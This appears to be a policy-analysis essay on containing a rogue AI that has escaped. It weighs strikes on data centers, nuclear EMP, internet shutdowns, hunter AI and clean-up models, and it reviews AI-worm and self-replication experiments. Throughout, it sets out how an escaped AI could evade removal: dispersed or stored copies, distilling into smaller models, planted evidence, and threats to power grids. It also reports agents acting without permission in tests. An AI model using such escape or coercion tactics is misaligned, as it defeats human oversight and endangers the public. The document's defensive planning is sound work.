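Bombing a data center in the United States, China or Russia means attacking a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger war. They also propose building big AI sites far from cities.

The recent wars are a reason for caution, because they show that one strike on a data center can bring another. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, explained the Yandex strikes by saying, "We always respond in kind." Ukraine and Russia were already at war, so the exchange doesn't show that hitting a data center would start one.

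The risk of war is much smaller if the host government agrees to the strike. If an AI captured a site in China, Chinese forces could destroy it without another country attacking China. This is a good reason to have the private channel to Beijing that participants in RAND's exercise asked for. If the host government refuses, the danger of war is as serious as critics of air strikes suppose.

Hidden and dispersed sites are a problem even if everyone consents, because much of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the large, known sites. Strikes can also make the next target harder to find. Yandex, for example, has opened secret sites since October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

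The largest data centers are hard to hide from satellites, so an AI that lost them would have to work with much less computing power. That would hinder an AI that needs tens of thousands of chips for research or hacking, but it would matter little to one trying only to survive. If copies of the AI were scattered across many machines, there would be no sensible target to bomb. Disabling those machines by force would take an attack that affects a whole region, such as a nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

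A strike could also hit the wrong data center. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. A foreign government would have less information, and an AI could plant evidence that pointed to someone else's data center.

Even the right building may hold other users' data and services besides the AI. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that data centers "don't carry a sticker" identifying military data, and one server hall can serve both an army and ordinary businesses. Yandex's cloud had about 64,000 customers, and the October strikes disrupted shops, internet providers and an online psychotherapy service.

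Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections so that countries can tell a dangerous project from an everyday AI service. Inspections would help with sites listed before a crisis, but they would not reveal which customer's account an escaped AI was using at the time. Because people can reverse a disconnection but not the destruction of a building, it makes sense to demand much stronger evidence for a strike, although the extra time needed to gather it also helps the AI.

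### Whether armed forces could still act

Armed forces increasingly depend on companies and buildings they might have to attack. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including its use of Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle supply the Pentagon's main cloud program. Experts cited in *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (Axios, 2026) say the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace lost data centers, particularly in wartime.

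This dependence could undermine a strike in two ways. Bombing a large commercial site might cut off computing that the attacking force needs. Or the AI might already have access to military systems, where it could read the plans, alter a target list or imitate a commander's voice.

A single strike needs fairly little of this technology. A crew needs a map reference, a working weapon and an order it can trust. Air forces bombed buildings for decades before cloud computing existed. Commanders could send the order by courier or over an old radio, with codes printed on paper. They might have to give up weapons that rely on satellite navigation or networked planning software, which would make the strike less accurate and more dangerous to people near the target.

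Without modern networks, which the AI might have compromised by then, armed forces would find it much harder to hit dozens of sites in several countries within a few minutes. Strikes are therefore least likely to succeed against an AI that has spread to many countries. They are most likely to succeed against one known site on a country's own territory, but soldiers could usually walk into such a site and cut the power at the breakers instead.

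Governments could test how much their militaries depend on commercial cloud services and AI models by running an exercise with both switched off. Crews would have to plan a mission, confirm the order and check the damage using only the remaining systems. Any failures would show which systems need a backup that doesn't depend on the AI the military might have to fight.

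## Shutting down the internet or using an electromagnetic pulse

If an AI is running on thousands of machines in dozens of countries, people would need a way to affect all the machines at once, rather than one building at a time. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, considers three possibilities: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI that hunts the rogue one. Vermeer chose these because the United States might be able to use them alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

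The RAND scenario is an extreme emergency in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government, and may be able to function without human maintainers. An AI that has seized only some resources is weaker because it still needs technicians and power companies. A measure that fails in the RAND scenario might therefore work against it, but would do just as much harm to everyone else.

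### How an electromagnetic pulse damages electronics

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground gives off gamma rays, which knock electrons out of the air below. Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and their motion produces a powerful burst of radio energy. The explosion is too high to flatten buildings, but the radio burst reaches the ground over a huge area.

The pulse has three parts. The first, E1, lasts about a millionth of a second and does the most damage to electronics. E2 has effects similar to those of lightning. E3 is slower and drives currents through long power lines, which can wreck parts of the grid. Vermeer looks mainly at E1, because the aim is to destroy the hardware the AI runs on.

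The standard estimate of E1's peak strength is 50,000 volts per meter. At that strength, a wire one centimeter long picks up 500 volts, while the core of a modern chip runs on about one volt. Longer wires pick up more, so equipment attached to long cables is most at risk. The field levels off at around 50,000 volts per meter, so a more powerful bomb hardly helps.

Buildings weaken the pulse considerably. Metal siding with no windows cuts the field to a tenth, so the same short wire would pick up 50 volts. Brick and concrete walls block less of the field, but still a useful amount. Many devices also have protection against static electricity, which would absorb part of the surge. The main targets would probably be large data centers, which may be among the best-shielded buildings.

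The strong part of the pulse also covers much less ground than the weak part. To produce the peak field at ground level, the weapon has to explode at an altitude below about 100 kilometers. A burst at that height affects more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of the peak strength.

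Vermeer uses that area to estimate how many weapons a worldwide attack would take. Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land. If each weapon covered 100,000 square kilometers at high strength, hitting 10% of the land would take about 150 detonations, and hitting all of it would take about 1,500. The contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100.

The 10% is only an illustration, and an AI that expected the attack could keep copies in the other 90%. The attackers would also have to space out the detonations, because each one ionizes the atmosphere, which then needs time to recover. Nobody knows how long that takes. Between detonations, an AI could send its weights out of an area that the attackers had not yet hit.

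### Four assumptions behind using a pulse

Vermeer argues that a pulse would be a workable answer to a rogue AI only if four things were true:

1. The pulse damages or disrupts enough of the electronics that the AI depends on.
2. The United States has enough suitable weapons, and enough missiles to deliver them.
3. The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and keep fighting.
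4. Other nuclear powers do not answer with a massive nuclear attack.

The damage from an electromagnetic pulse would depend on the shielding, the wiring, the direction each device faces and whether it is switched on, and Vermeer sees no practical way to determine it short of setting off a real pulse. Power lines are probably more vulnerable than servers, so the attack might cut off the AI's electricity even where the chips survived. But a data center whose generators still worked could run for about two days on stored fuel. An unplugged backup drive would probably survive because it has no long wires to pick up the surge. A pulse might therefore stop many running copies of the AI and still be a poor way to eradicate it.

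Vermeer assumes that the United States has, or could get, enough electromagnetic pulse weapons for a short list of targets, such as all the data centers in one country. But a government that has such a list can use less destructive methods, such as cutting the power to those sites. A pulse has an advantage only when nobody knows where the AI's copies are, and then the attackers would need hundreds of weapons and could still miss some.

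The third assumption looks weakest if the AI can wait. Survivors would have to search for remnants of it without reliable electricity, telephones or computers, while trying to find food and clean water. In the RAND scenario, the AI might recover first by using shielded robots or restoring itself from backups. An AI without robots would need people to rebuild the grid before it could do anything, but its files could remain intact on a drive until then.

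Retaliation may be the biggest danger. Other governments would see American missiles coming towards them, and Vermeer writes that this would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike, even to US partners. Warning them and explaining the purpose might prevent a war. But they would have to believe the explanation, and the time spent convincing them would remove much of the reason to choose a weapon that one country can use quickly and alone.

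Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, particularly if the effect had to be global. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed the RAND paper, mentions a pulse only as a possible way to shut down power and production, his most drastic class of response.

### Three ways to attack the internet

The purpose of a worldwide internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and existing copies from coordinating. This would be difficult because the internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, with few if any central points that people could switch off.

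The networks find each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbors which addresses it can deliver data to, and the neighbors pass the announcement on. A small group of very large carriers (Tier 1 providers) connects the rest. If all of them withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

To do this alone, the US government would need to control almost every Tier 1 provider at once. Most are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list. Automatic monitoring systems might also detect the sudden change and undo it. Even if the withdrawal worked, a capable AI could set up new routes through smaller networks it controlled.

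An attacker could also disrupt routing by stealing or taking over the cryptographic keys behind BGPSec, a security system that checks whether routing announcements are genuine. These checks depend on five regional registries, so someone who controlled the registries' keys could make large networks invisible to others. But the attack affects only networks that use BGPSec, and few do. In a non-representative 2022 survey of network operators, only 15% had even reviewed or tested an early version.

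The domain name system (DNS) is an easier target for the United States. It translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of these organizations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. However, each "server" is a group of machines, and the groups together contain nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Other computers also store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers went down.

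The more serious problem is that software doesn't need domain names. If DNS went down, an AI that had saved the numerical addresses of its machines could still contact them, while most people would be unable to reach their bank's website. Attacking DNS, which Vermeer calls "a solution to a human problem", would therefore hurt people more than the AI.

The remaining option is to cut physical connections. Internet exchange points are buildings where many companies connect their networks to exchange traffic, and more than 1,500 are active. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents, and over 600 are in use or planned.

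Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest internet exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. A 2016 estimate found that 50–70% of all traffic passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. But Vermeer considers complete physical disconnection impossible to achieve quickly enough to be useful. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic could still travel by satellite, through domestic networks and over large companies' private links.

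### What a slower internet would do to an AI

A partial shutdown could still help, because copying a large model takes a lot of bandwidth. A one-terabyte file takes 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, 22 hours at 100 megabits per second (a good home connection), and about three months at one megabit per second. Slowing an AI's connections to one megabit per second would give people more time to find the machines that already hold a copy.

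Messages are much smaller than a model's weights, so slowing the network would do little to stop copies from coordinating. A page of instructions gets through in a fraction of a second even at one megabit per second. A shutdown would do more harm to an AI that had split a single model across computers in many homes, because those computers have to exchange partial results for every word the model produces. A copy that fits on one machine could keep running without a connection.

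All three ways of attacking the internet contain the AI without eradicating it. People would still have to find and wipe each infected machine, and organize the search without the internet. Gruetzemacher notes that even a partial network shutdown can disrupt an AI, though the AI would probably keep spreading somewhere. He would keep such a measure in place until people had verified that the threat was gone. A shutdown that stops card payments, traffic control and much of industry could therefore have to last a very long time.

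### National shutdowns

Governments have shut down the internet within their own borders, usually to control unrest. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect. They cut off most of the country's networks within an hour, and service returned after about five days. In November 2019, Iran cut most of its internet connections to other countries for about a week, while many domestic services kept working.

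Egypt's providers used essentially the method Vermeer describes for the whole world. It worked because they were on Egyptian territory, where the government could give them orders. Washington has no such authority over carriers in Europe or Asia. Vermeer suggests that controlling the American Tier 1 providers might be enough to isolate the United States from everyone else.

National shutdowns leave some connections open, however. During Egypt's, one provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online most of the time, and some people dialed foreign providers over ordinary telephone lines. A government trying to keep crowds from organizing can tolerate such small gaps, but an AI needs only one open line to send instructions. Under a shutdown like Iran's, the AI could also keep spreading among machines inside the country.

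If many governments disconnected in the same hour, they could come close to a global shutdown without anyone seizing control of foreign companies. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for this by installing equipment that can split up national networks and negotiating agreements to cut the links between countries. He also wants the equipment to disconnect networks automatically if anyone tampers with it. That would stop an AI from holding the network open, but it would also let an AI cause an internet blackout by tampering with the equipment.

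### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, thousands of people had to decide at short notice whether to take their own systems offline. Details had leaked on October 20 of two severe flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws let attackers take over a web server without a password, and the fix was not due until the next day, according to The New Indian Express' *Websites go dark worldwide after critical security flaws found using AI* (2026). The US National Security Agency told organizations to install the fix immediately or disconnect.

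Many website operators disconnected before the fix was out. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) lists Nintendo and several governments among those that took services down. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, switched off some systems as a precaution. Some BBC program pages also went offline, but the BBC had not yet confirmed why, according to *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (Graphic Online, 2026).

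Finland went furthest. Its state IT center, Valtori, began shutting down the government's public web services on October 21. Demokraatti's *Valtori* (2026) reports that nobody had broken into them and that the shutdown was purely a precaution. Valtori warned the same day that restoring everything could take weeks, partly because staff had to test each system after updating it, according to Demokraatti's *Valtorilta ikävä ilmoitus* (2026). Lapin Kansa's *Valtori* (2026) reports that staff had repaired the main systems that affect citizens by October 23. Wikimedia was much quicker, declaring its emergency maintenance complete at 00:30 UTC on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

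The episode is an encouraging sign that people are willing to act. Officials and companies accepted real disruption within hours because of a warning, without a court order. It is harder to judge how much harm they prevented. Greig reports that as of October 21, the security company watchTowr had seen attempts to exploit the flaws but no successful ones, and did not expect that to last.

But these organizations were protecting themselves, and they expected to be back online soon. They also closed only their websites, so their staff could still use the internet to download the fix and talk to one another. In a shutdown aimed at an AI, people would have to give up services that were working normally, mainly to protect others, without knowing when they would get them back.

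The owners who disconnected were also the ones paying attention. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the security company Detectify, told Greig that roughly half of all PHP websites run versions too old to receive the fix, and that usually "nobody is watching them either". The machines running these sites would be the easiest for an AI to seize and keep. In the scattered copies case, a voluntary shutdown would therefore miss most of the 20,000 machines, because their owners wouldn't know anything was wrong.

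### AI that hunts AI

The third option in the RAND paper is to use software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds, both narrow tools with little or no ability to set their own goals.

"Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and run useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI with less computing power. They would have to break into machines and keep changing so that the AI couldn't wipe them out. Ideally, they would have a kill switch, but the AI might find it and use it. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, since stopping the AI could matter more than cleaning up afterwards.

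A "hunter/killer AI" would enter infected machines and remove the rogue AI. It is the only option designed to eradicate the AI while leaving the machines usable, so it could also let humans recapture them. It would need to be good at breaking into computers, able to defeat an opponent that adapts, and reliably under human control.

The hacking skill already exists. The security company Calif found the PHP flaws in August 2026 with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, found them independently a few weeks later. Graphic Online reports that AI helped Wiz build working attacks on several applications within hours. But defenders would have to find a way into each infected machine, and a careful AI would fix the flaw it used to get in.

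Vermeer suspects that the other two requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that has to wait for human approval might lose to an opponent that doesn't. But a hunter that is free to plan, spread and change its methods is a second AI that could escape human control. Other AI systems could act as guardrails, but they might slow the hunter down too much to win. The Hugging Face break-in shows that the risk of losing control is real, since OpenAI's agents attacked the company while working on an authorized hacking test.

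Even a simple program designed to remove other software can do damage. In 2003, someone released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows machines, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia generated so much traffic searching for new machines that it clogged networks, including some that Air Canada used for check-in.

The best argument for a hunter is that it could have far more computing power than the rogue AI. The rogue AI can use only the machines it steals, while people could give the hunter whole data centers. At its August size, Colossus 2 alone could supply the equivalent of 55 Nvidia H100 chips for each of the 20,000 hacked machines in the scattered copies case. Vermeer thinks such an advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep a hunter under control, if more computing power makes it more capable.

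### Using the options together

Vermeer suggests using the options in layers. Hunting tools could go first, an internet shutdown could then keep the surviving copies from spreading, and the pulse would remain a last resort. The hunting tools would need to go before the shutdown because they use the network to reach infected machines. Once the shutdown begins, each tool can clean only the machine or local network it is already on, and it can no longer report back or receive an order to stop.

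He concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. He considers AI tools relatively promising but highly speculative, and calls for more research. He also thinks governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, since many local and national responses together could do more than one country acting alone. Because people may have no good way to end such a crisis, he concludes that they need to prevent it.

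The paper covers only part of what people could do. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as splitting up networks or cutting the power to data centers, and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He briefly considered air strikes and high-powered microwave weapons but set them aside because they would be hard to use on a global scale. His pessimism therefore applies to sudden, worldwide action by one country. It applies much less to a partial seizure in which the AI occupies a few known sites, or to an AI that several governments tackle together.

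For the scattered copies case, governments making such a joint plan would need to agree in advance on who could order the disconnection, how officials would talk to one another once it began, and which connections would stay open for the clean-up. If 30 countries containing 90% of the hacked machines took part, the other 2,000 machines would still be online elsewhere. The 30 countries would then have to decide whether to reconnect to networks where the AI was still running.

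## Copies that spread while others are removed

Whether an AI can regrow after a clean-up depends on what kind of copy survives and whether people remove copies faster than the AI makes new ones.

### Stored, running and persistent copies

A stored copy is a file of weights on a drive. It does nothing by itself and uses no electricity, so investigators have no activity to look for. A running copy occupies chips and draws power, and people can stop it by switching off the machine or closing the account. A persistent copy is a running copy that can also earn or steal what it needs to keep going, including replacements for machines it loses.

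Some agents can spread without copying any model weights. *Personality self-replicators* points out that OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf, and similar agents consist of text files of about 50 kilobytes. A one-terabyte file of weights is 20 million times larger. The text can be hidden almost anywhere, but the agent needs a model to run. If a company runs that model, it can refuse to serve the agent. If the model is open-weight, the agent can use any machine capable of running it.

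*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements for a copy to persist. Its expected income has to cover model running costs, tools, cloud services, payment fees and failed attempts. The company hosting it could still shut it down, so it also has to start new copies faster than people take old ones down.

So far, agents don't earn much. Qu and colleagues cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Running one of the cheapest models costs about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, so that agent might just have broken even. Renting a single chip at $3 an hour would cost $504 a week. In a 2025 test of freelance projects, agents completed only 2.5% to a professional standard. They have improved a great deal since, but Qu and colleagues found little evidence that an agent could support itself for long. An agent that steals computing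 power doesn't need to earn enough to cover these costs, because the hardware's owner pays for the electricity.

### Why small models have more hiding places

Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion weights (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). At one byte per weight, a model that size would need at least 63 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips need fast links to one another, so in practice the model has to run in a data center. A model with 30 billion weights needs only 30 gigabytes, so it fits on one chip.

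It can also run on much worse hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe tests at Anthropic on cheap household devices. Nolan reports that the researchers split a 26-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it slowly.

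An escaped frontier model can therefore run in only a few places, while a small model can run in millions. To use the rest, it would have to give up some of its ability. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) suggests that a capable AI could train a smaller model to imitate it, or hand its work to a different model. People would then be searching for a weaker AI with the same aims.

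Freely available models are also catching up with closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Those two models are still too large to run on a TV box.

### A worm that runs on stolen chips

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms rely on a fixed list of software flaws, so fixing those flaws can stop them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out a separate plan for each machine. The model fits on a single chip and is designed to run on hardware the worm has taken over, so no AI company could cut it off.

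The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. Five represented machines with AI chips. Copies on the other machines sent queries to a model running elsewhere. Each of the 15 runs started from one machine and lasted seven days without human help.

| Stage | Average number of machines, out of 33 |
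|---|---|
| The worm identified a real weakness | 31.3 |
| The worm gained full control | 23.1 |
| The worm started a new copy | 20.4 (62%) |

The copies took about five days to reach half the network. They made further copies for five generations on average, and for seven in the longest chains. Only 44% of attempts to gain control of a machine succeeded, but other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed. A defender therefore can't assume a machine is safe because it has survived one attempt.

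The 62% is not a forecast for a real company. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness and installed no antivirus software, active firewalls or other defenses. Every machine could reach every other, which a careful company would prevent. People also designed the worm to spread and wrote tools to help it install its copies. But they deliberately left out features that would help it hide.

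In the main runs, the copies also used a shared pool of chips instead of the ones they had captured. Guan and colleagues tested the use of captured chips separately, and the worm set up a working model and a new copy on a captured machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, rather than doubling repeatedly as people expect of a worm. The shared chips may have limited how fast the copies could work, or the network may have been too small. The experiment shows that this kind of worm can work, but it doesn't provide a reliable growth rate for the wider internet.

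### Other replication tests

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has the newest replication scores from an official body. The institute tests models on simplified versions of tasks an AI would need to do to replicate, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

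| Stage | Best model's score |
|---|---|
| Obtain weights | 80% |
| Obtain computing power | 84% |
| Copy itself onto that computing power | 46% |
| Keep its access | 70% |

If one model had all four scores, and each score was its chance of passing that stage, it would get through the whole sequence about 22% of the time. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously. It added that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate outside the test.

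By late October 2026, the institute's blog listed no newer replication results, but it did report that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. This makes the absence of spontaneous replication attempts in 2025 less reassuring, although the action was not itself replication.

Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence on easy targets. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights, running on one chip, broke into another machine and set up a copy of itself in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it was copying a Qwen model rather than its own weights, which are much larger. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company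 network with even moderate monitoring.

Anthropic released its own worm on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models tested, only the large GLM-5.2 completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps, and they improved when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

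Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that the number of copies of a worm built on them might double every few days. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Kurtzer objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without a login. His objection seems right about breaking in, which the test made easy, but it is weaker against the finding about installing and running a model on unfamiliar devices, which is a separate skill.

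*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two conflicting studies from 2025 and called the evidence for autonomous replication speculative. Guan and colleagues have since shown many generations of copying without human help, but on a network where nobody was removing the copies.

### Copying against removal

A simple model shows how much the speed of removal matters. Let N be the number of running copies. Each copy makes new ones at a rate of g per day, and people remove copies at a rate of k per day. The number then changes by (g − k)N per day, which gives

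N(t) = N₀ × e^((g − k)t)

where N₀ is the number at the start and t is the time in days. If k is larger than g, the copies die out. This is the same race between new copies and takedowns that Qu and colleagues describe.

If copies double every week, g is ln 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.099. Suppose k is 0.2, so a copy lasts five days on average. Starting from 20,000, the number of copies falls below one after ln 20,000 ÷ (0.2 − 0.099), or about 98 days. If copies doubled every three days instead, g would be about 0.231. The same clean-up would then fail, and the number of copies would double about every 22 days even with the removals.

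Suppose that people never find 200 of the 20,000 copies, or 1%. If those 200 doubled every week, they would grow back to 20,000 in ln 100 ÷ 0.099, or about 47 days. Removing the others takes 98 days, so the hidden copies could grow back first. If the new copies were as well hidden as their parents, investigators on day 47 would see about 180 copies left and think they had nearly finished, while 20,000 others were running.

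If the new copies made by hidden ones were as easy to find as ordinary copies, the total would settle at about 400, half of them hidden and half new. People could contain the AI at that level for as long as they kept removing copies, but they would not eradicate it.

The equation describes averages, but very small groups of copies can die out by luck. Suppose one copy survives, and people find copies only half as fast as the AI makes them. The survivor and all its descendants still have about a 50% chance of disappearing. With ten survivors, that chance drops to about 0.1%. Finding the last few copies is therefore worth a great deal of effort, even if some escape.

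### How many chips there are to take

Copies can't keep doubling once they run out of machines. If the AI can use M machines, the daily change in N becomes gN(1 − N/M) − kN, and growth slows as N approaches M.

Epoch AI's 2026 figures allow a rough guess at the upper limit. If the sites Epoch covers had the same ratio of chips to power as Colossus 2 had in August, their 15.7 gigawatts would support the equivalent of about 18 million H100 chips. If those sites hold a little under half of the world's capacity, the worldwide total is around 40 million.

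If each copy needed one chip, 20,000 copies doubling every week would fill all 40 million chips in about 11 weeks. If a frontier model needed 63 chips per copy, the same chips could hold only about 600,000 copies. Neither model could fill the chips unnoticed, because most are busy with work that somebody is paying for. If the AI could secretly use 1% of them, the limit for a one-chip model would be 400,000 copies. Many more copies could run on ordinary computers and household devices, but slowly.

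If people remove copies at a rate k that is lower than the rate g at which the AI makes them, the number of copies settles at M × (1 − k/g), where M is the maximum number that could exist. With M at 400,000, k at 0.05 and g at 0.1, about 200,000 copies remain. The ceiling limits how many copies there can be, but it doesn't help people remove the rest.

It also shows why wiping a machine isn't enough. A wiped machine with the same weakness can be taken over again, so M stays the same. Fixing the weakness lowers M permanently unless the AI finds another way in.

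### Worms that outlived their clean-ups

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, shows how slow removal can be. It appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used, and by January 2009 it had spread to an estimated 9 to 15 million machines. Security companies and internet authorities worked to block the web addresses it used to receive commands. That largely stopped its creators from using it, but Microsoft's security software was still detecting it on about 1.7 million machines in mid-2011, and an estimated 400,000 still had it in mid-2015.

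If those two counts are comparable, the number of infected machines fell by about 0.1% a day. At that rate, 20,000 copies would take 27 years to fall below one. The 98-day clean-up estimate assumes a net decline of 10% a day, about 100 times as fast.

Owners have more reason to notice an AI than they had to notice Conficker, because a language model keeps a powerful chip busy, which makes the machine hot, slow and expensive to run. Removal should therefore go faster, at least where somebody is paying attention. But Guan and colleagues' worm could exploit weaknesses that became public after its model's training had ended, whereas Conficker couldn't use a new way in once people had fixed the flaws it relied on.

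### When a few copies survive

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, written by a participant, describes a scenario exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might soon surpass people. The players, who included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials, faced an AI that had very obviously gone rogue. They agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but it took them a few months to "properly lock things down". By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers.

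At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost. They expected the AI to outmaneuver everyone else and find a way to expand, perhaps by hacking or by manipulating people. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have competed with it.

This was the players' judgment, not an event in the game, and it depends heavily on how clever an AI can be when running on a few computers. Today's largest models need dozens of linked chips. A few ordinary computers could store such a model but would run it extremely slowly, if at all. The players' conclusion would be more convincing if a superhuman model could fit on home computers.

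A few hidden copies of present models may stay harmless, because they would think slowly and earn little while defenders had whole data centers and newer models. The Conficker worm survived on hundreds of thousands of machines for years after defenders cut it off from its creators, but it did little. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects the future internet to resemble an ecology of attacking and defending agents. In such a world, a few more hostile copies might be only a nuisance.

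The reply is strongest when the survivors can't obtain better hardware. A copy with access to $30 million in bitcoin, as in the rented compute case, wouldn't have to stay on a TV box. The AI Security Institute also suggests that frontier models may be kept from replicating in the wild more by a lack of ability than by a lack of motive, so it would be unwise to count on hidden copies choosing to stay quiet. Defenders also lose their advantage if they switch off their own AI, as the players did.

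People who insisted on being certain that no copy survived would have to accept severe damage. Even a technological "reset", as Carlsmith calls shutting down the internet or destroying every computer, might miss a copy on an unplugged drive, which could then run on whatever computers people built next. A reset makes sense only if the surviving copies could do more damage than the reset itself, which seems unlikely if there are only a few slow ones. The fourth condition is less demanding, because it allows some copies to survive as long as they can't regrow.

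### The scattered copies case, worked through

Suppose each of the 20,000 hacked machines runs a copy of a small open-weight model, and the number of copies doubles every week. A security company finds a copy on a customer's server and publishes a way to recognize the others, and the clean-up starts that day. If it had started a week earlier, there would have been only 10,000 copies to remove.

Some owners respond much faster than others. The table uses invented but plausible figures, and new copies land on the three groups of machines in the same proportions.

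| Machines | Share of copies | Average time before someone removes a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with IT staff | 70% | 3.3 days |
| Home computers | 25% | 20 days |
| Machines that nobody watches | 5% | 200 days |

An average new copy lasts 0.7 × 3.3 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.05 × 200, or about 17 days. In that time it makes about 1.7 new copies, so the clean-up will eventually fail. The unwatched machines are 5% of the total but account for ten of those 17 days.

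IT staff would clear their servers quickly, and the total number of copies would fall to about 9,600 in a little over three weeks. It would then rise slowly as copies on neglected machines replaced the ones people had removed, and would be back at 20,000 about 19 weeks after the clean-up began. Officials who judged the clean-up by its first three weeks might well end it too soon.

Asking the IT staff to work twice as fast would barely help, because an average copy would still make 1.6 new ones. Dealing with the slow groups through their internet providers would work much better, since providers can disconnect a machine whose owner doesn't respond.

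If providers cut off the unwatched machines after 20 days on average, each copy would make about 0.8 new ones, and the total would shrink, but it would take more than two years to fall below one copy. If they cut off both home computers and unwatched machines after ten days on average, each copy would make about 0.5 new ones, and the copies would be gone in a little over five months.

The providers would need legal authority in nearly every country to disconnect paying customers. Suppose a tenth of new copies land in countries that refuse to help. If copies there last more than about 100 days, they will make enough new ones to keep the AI going, however well other countries remove theirs. The other countries could cut their internet links to those places, with all the harms of a shutdown, or offer those governments help removing the copies.

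Investigators would have an easier job if the AI were organized like Guan and colleagues' worm. Five of the 33 machines in that network represented machines with AI chips. With the same proportion here, about 3,000 machines would run the model for all 20,000. Investigators could find those 3,000 by tracing the requests that the weaker machines sent, and shut them down first. The rest would still need cleaning, but the AI's software on them couldn't plan anything until it reached another model.

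The search also has to continue after the last discovery. If a single missed copy doubled every week, there would be about 1,000 copies after ten weeks, and somebody would probably have noticed by then. Ten weeks without a new discovery would be fairly good evidence that no copy was still spreading. But a copy could have stopped spreading in order to wait, or could be stored on an unplugged drive, so antivirus companies would have to keep checking for this AI for years, long after the providers had reconnected their customers.

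## Threats and dependence that raise the cost of a shutdown

People who can find an AI's hardware and keep its copies from spreading again may still leave it running because a shutdown would do too much harm. The AI could threaten to black out a city if anyone attacks it. It could also run a service that people need, or share a building with one, so that switching it off would do harm even without a threat. Some people might defend it because they profit from it, are attached to it or think deleting it would be wrong.

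### What makes a threat work

For a threat against a power grid, a hospital or a water supply to work, the AI has to be able to do the damage. Officials also have to believe that it will do the damage if they attack and hold back if they don't. If they expect the damage either way, they have no reason to give in.

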